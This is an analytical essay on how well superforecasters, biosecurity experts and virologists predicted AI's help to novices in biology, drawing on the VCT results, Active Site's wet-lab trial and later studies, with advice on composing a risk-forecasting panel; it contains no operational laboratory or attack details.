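FRI asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most respondents, including superforecasters, expected this after 2030. FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. One of the models SecureBio tested before release in 2026 outperformed all the experts.

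Nobody will be able to score the epidemic estimates as clearly. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so a year without one would barely favour the lower estimate.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding test of whether AI helps people. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

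For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours each weekday in a laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Nobody gave them a protocol or showed them how to use the equipment, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

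Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

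So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, so AI developers were funding a test of their own products. But the funders had no authority over the design, and Active Site registered the trial's main outcome in advance.

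### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants in each group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column shows the forecast with AI divided by the forecast without it.

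| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. If each person with AI had a 27% chance of finishing, four or fewer would finish in less than one in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen in about one in 280. The 12% forecast for the internet group is less clearly wrong, because if it were right, a result as low as 6.6% would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

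The superforecasters came closest to the percentages of beginners who succeeded, and the virologists were furthest away. But uplift matters more for a decision about release. Going by the medians, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists' ratio is closer to both the main result and the pooled estimate of 1.4. They seem to have overestimated beginners more than they overestimated AI. However, a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

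The statistical evidence that the groups differed is also weak. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.239 and 0.727 respectively. Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their respondents. They call the order of the three groups robust because it stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples, but it could have changed in nearly a quarter of them.

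A ranking of individuals gives somewhat stronger evidence. Across twelve questions about the trial, the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If all 77 people had been equally skilled, a top 15 without any virologists would occur only about 1.5% of the time. But beginners did badly in this one trial, so anyone who habitually gave low numbers would have scored well. Weighting people by their performance on these questions would have rewarded the same habit.

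### Underrating test scores and overrating practical help

Experts expected too little of AI on a test, the VCT, and too much of it in a laboratory. These errors are compatible because the VCT measures what a model can answer on its own when a specialist has already described the problem in the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

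Virologists know how hard the VCT is for people, so a high score by a machine probably seemed distant to them. But different things may be hard for a model trained on a vast amount of technical text. Lack of knowledge about virology can't explain the error, since virologists and superforecasters both made it. They apparently underestimated how fast AI was improving.

Practical success depends on several steps, so overestimating just one can make the whole forecast wrong. Active Site made this mistake when planning the trial. It expected 58% of the AI group to succeed with the cells and 85.5% to assemble the DNA correctly. In the trial, 69% succeeded with the cells, but only 16% (12 of 77) assembled the DNA.

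Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reason in the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that many people had failed to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, a step that required no laboratory skill. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 27 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

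In the original trial, 56 of the 60 counted as choosing correctly because any request that included the right fragments qualified, even if it also included wrong ones. By that measure, poor laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. The new analysis suggests that bad advice from the models was also important. The 41% may still understate the importance of laboratory skill, because people who chose the right fragments were probably more capable in other ways too.

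Experts may also treat all laboratory skill as equally hard to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic techniques, which they say a person can learn alone within weeks, from diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years. They and their co-authors work for SecureBio, whose business depends on biological risk being serious, but the distinction is useful when writing questions for a panel. The question "Will beginners lack practical skill?" covers both kinds, so a virologist could answer yes while thinking of a problem that the beginners would never reach.

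The participants made the same mistake as the forecasters. As the trial went on, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it was helping less. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed with the cells.

### Whether recruitment explains the errors

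For the 2025 study, FRI invited researchers from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and staff of biosecurity think tanks. It chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity and 17% only in laboratory biology.

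Workshops and think tanks on biosecurity attract worried people, so recruiting from them may have raised the estimates of epidemic risk. The superforecasters had no such reason to worry, yet their risk estimates were similar. Worry is a poor explanation for the error about the VCT, because people who worry about AI would presumably expect it to improve quickly. A more likely explanation is that FRI selected nobody specifically for knowing how fast AI models were improving, although some of the workshop participants may have known.

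Parry and colleagues don't explain how they recruited the biosecurity experts and virologists they surveyed about the trial. If they drew on people already interested in AI risk, this could help explain why the forecasts for the AI group were too high, but it wouldn't explain why virologists were so optimistic about beginners who had only the internet. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is at first, or were thinking of their own students, who can ask a supervisor.

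A panel of enthusiasts might have made the same error about uplift as a panel of alarmed experts, because people who hope that AI will speed up research and people who fear that it will help terrorists both tend to believe that it is powerful. Balancing the two groups would not correct this belief. That would require a trial, or someone who doubted that the tool worked well.

### How the trial changed people's estimates

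Three months after the initial survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having learned the results of the trial. They had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. In the second survey, 26 people lowered this estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

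This change is small for such a surprising result, but it may be reasonable because the definition included accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with beginners and chatbots. The trial also did not cover trained scientists who misuse AI.

In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that the new evidence and seeing one another's forecasts led respondents to a consensus. As with Delphi, the design can't separate learning from conformity, because respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts together.

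Respondents also estimated what the outbreak risk would be if someone repeated the trial with newer models and got certain results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. Conditional forecasts like these would let a panel do much of its work before a model is finished.

But experts do not always update their estimates as their conditional forecasts imply. In the 2025 study, the median expert had said that the annual risk would be 1.5% once AI matched a top team on the VCT. AI had already done so by the time FRI ran the survey about the trial, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions, so the experts may not have contradicted themselves. Experts may also decide, sometimes with good reason, that a test matters less once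 AI has passed it. Even so, a developer that had planned to act on the 1.5% would have needed to ask its panel again when the condition came true.

The second survey also shows how strongly one result can affect expectations. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 27%. Afterwards, respondents expected 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and only 11% in 2030. They had overestimated how much AI would help in practice, and may now be underestimating how quickly that help will grow.

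### What later studies add

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 beginners on computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. They used several of the same models as Active Site's participants, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the better result did not depend on newer AI. The models working alone often beat the beginners who used them, which suggests that the beginners didn't know how to get the best answers or didn't recognise good answers when they got them.

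A developer's own study of attack planning found less uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people without specialist expertise to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model from the start, some used only public tools, and some planned first without the model and then with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. The lead researchers work for Amazon, which develops such models, though they set their criteria in advance and published a partly unfavourable result.

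These studies tested different tasks (answering a question, writing a plan and growing cells), so their results don't contradict one another. The effect also depends on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Active Site found no clear sign of this in its cell task, but almost all its participants were beginners.

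Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that models made in the trial, and that they cope better with badly written questions. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have assembled the DNA, instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, and they would still have had to produce the virus, but it shows how much the result could depend on the quality of the advice, which has since improved.

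People may also need to do less by hand. *ABC-Bench (2026)* reports that an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. A trial of beginners' manual skills is weak evidence of what someone with access to such a robot could do.

Other evidence suggests that practical work remains difficult for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave leading models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratories had decided. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so a model could lose marks for a sensible alternative. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI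 a lot but it helped them less in the laboratory.

A developer shouldn't use the 5.2% as an estimate of what beginners could do with a late-2026 model. The trial remains good evidence that test scores can be a poor guide to practical help, and that experts can misjudge the difference. The trial is even less informative for the developer of a specialised protein-design model, because it tested general-purpose models and none of its tasks involved designing a protein. New written tests won't necessarily provide the missing evidence. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many existing tasks no longer provide new information about models, though the hardest ones still do.

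### Whether to add superforecasters to a panel

The two studies involve knowledge of laboratory work, AI and forecasting. Organisers often treat these as one kind of knowledge, but a famous virologist may have only the first. A laboratory expert can explain where a beginner will get stuck. An AI expert can say what the next model is likely to do and how users misread its answers. A skilled forecaster can turn those explanations into a probability, starting from how often similar attempts have succeeded.

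Consulting superforecasters would have improved the estimates of how many beginners would succeed. A developer that asked only the 17 virologists would have received estimates of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while the whole group of 77 estimated 12% and 27%. Superforecasters also rarely have a use for a protein-design model, so few of them are enthusiasts.

Superforecasters would not have helped with the VCT, however, since they also expected AI to take until after 2030. Their lower estimates may partly reflect habit. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in an earlier FRI tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than specialists did. When an event is rare, a low forecast nearly always looks good afterwards, even if the true risk was higher. A developer that added superforecasters mainly to bring down an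 alarming estimate would be choosing its panel to get the answer it wanted.

For the protein model, a panel of twelve might include five people who know the laboratory work, three who study what AI models can do and how people use them, and four superforecasters. At least one of the laboratory experts should teach beginners. No experiment supports these exact numbers. The superforecasters could question the specialists between the two rounds of private estimates. A question such as "How many of your students managed this the first time?" might have helped the virologists. The superforecasters would need a briefing on the technical terms and would follow the same confidentiality rules as everyone else.

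The organisers should publish a separate median for each of these groups, and for people with and without a stake in the release. If the developer also runs a trial with beginners, it can collect each group's forecasts beforehand and publish them with the result. Several trials, including some in which AI helps a lot, should make it clearer whether superforecasters are more accurate or just tend to give lower numbers.
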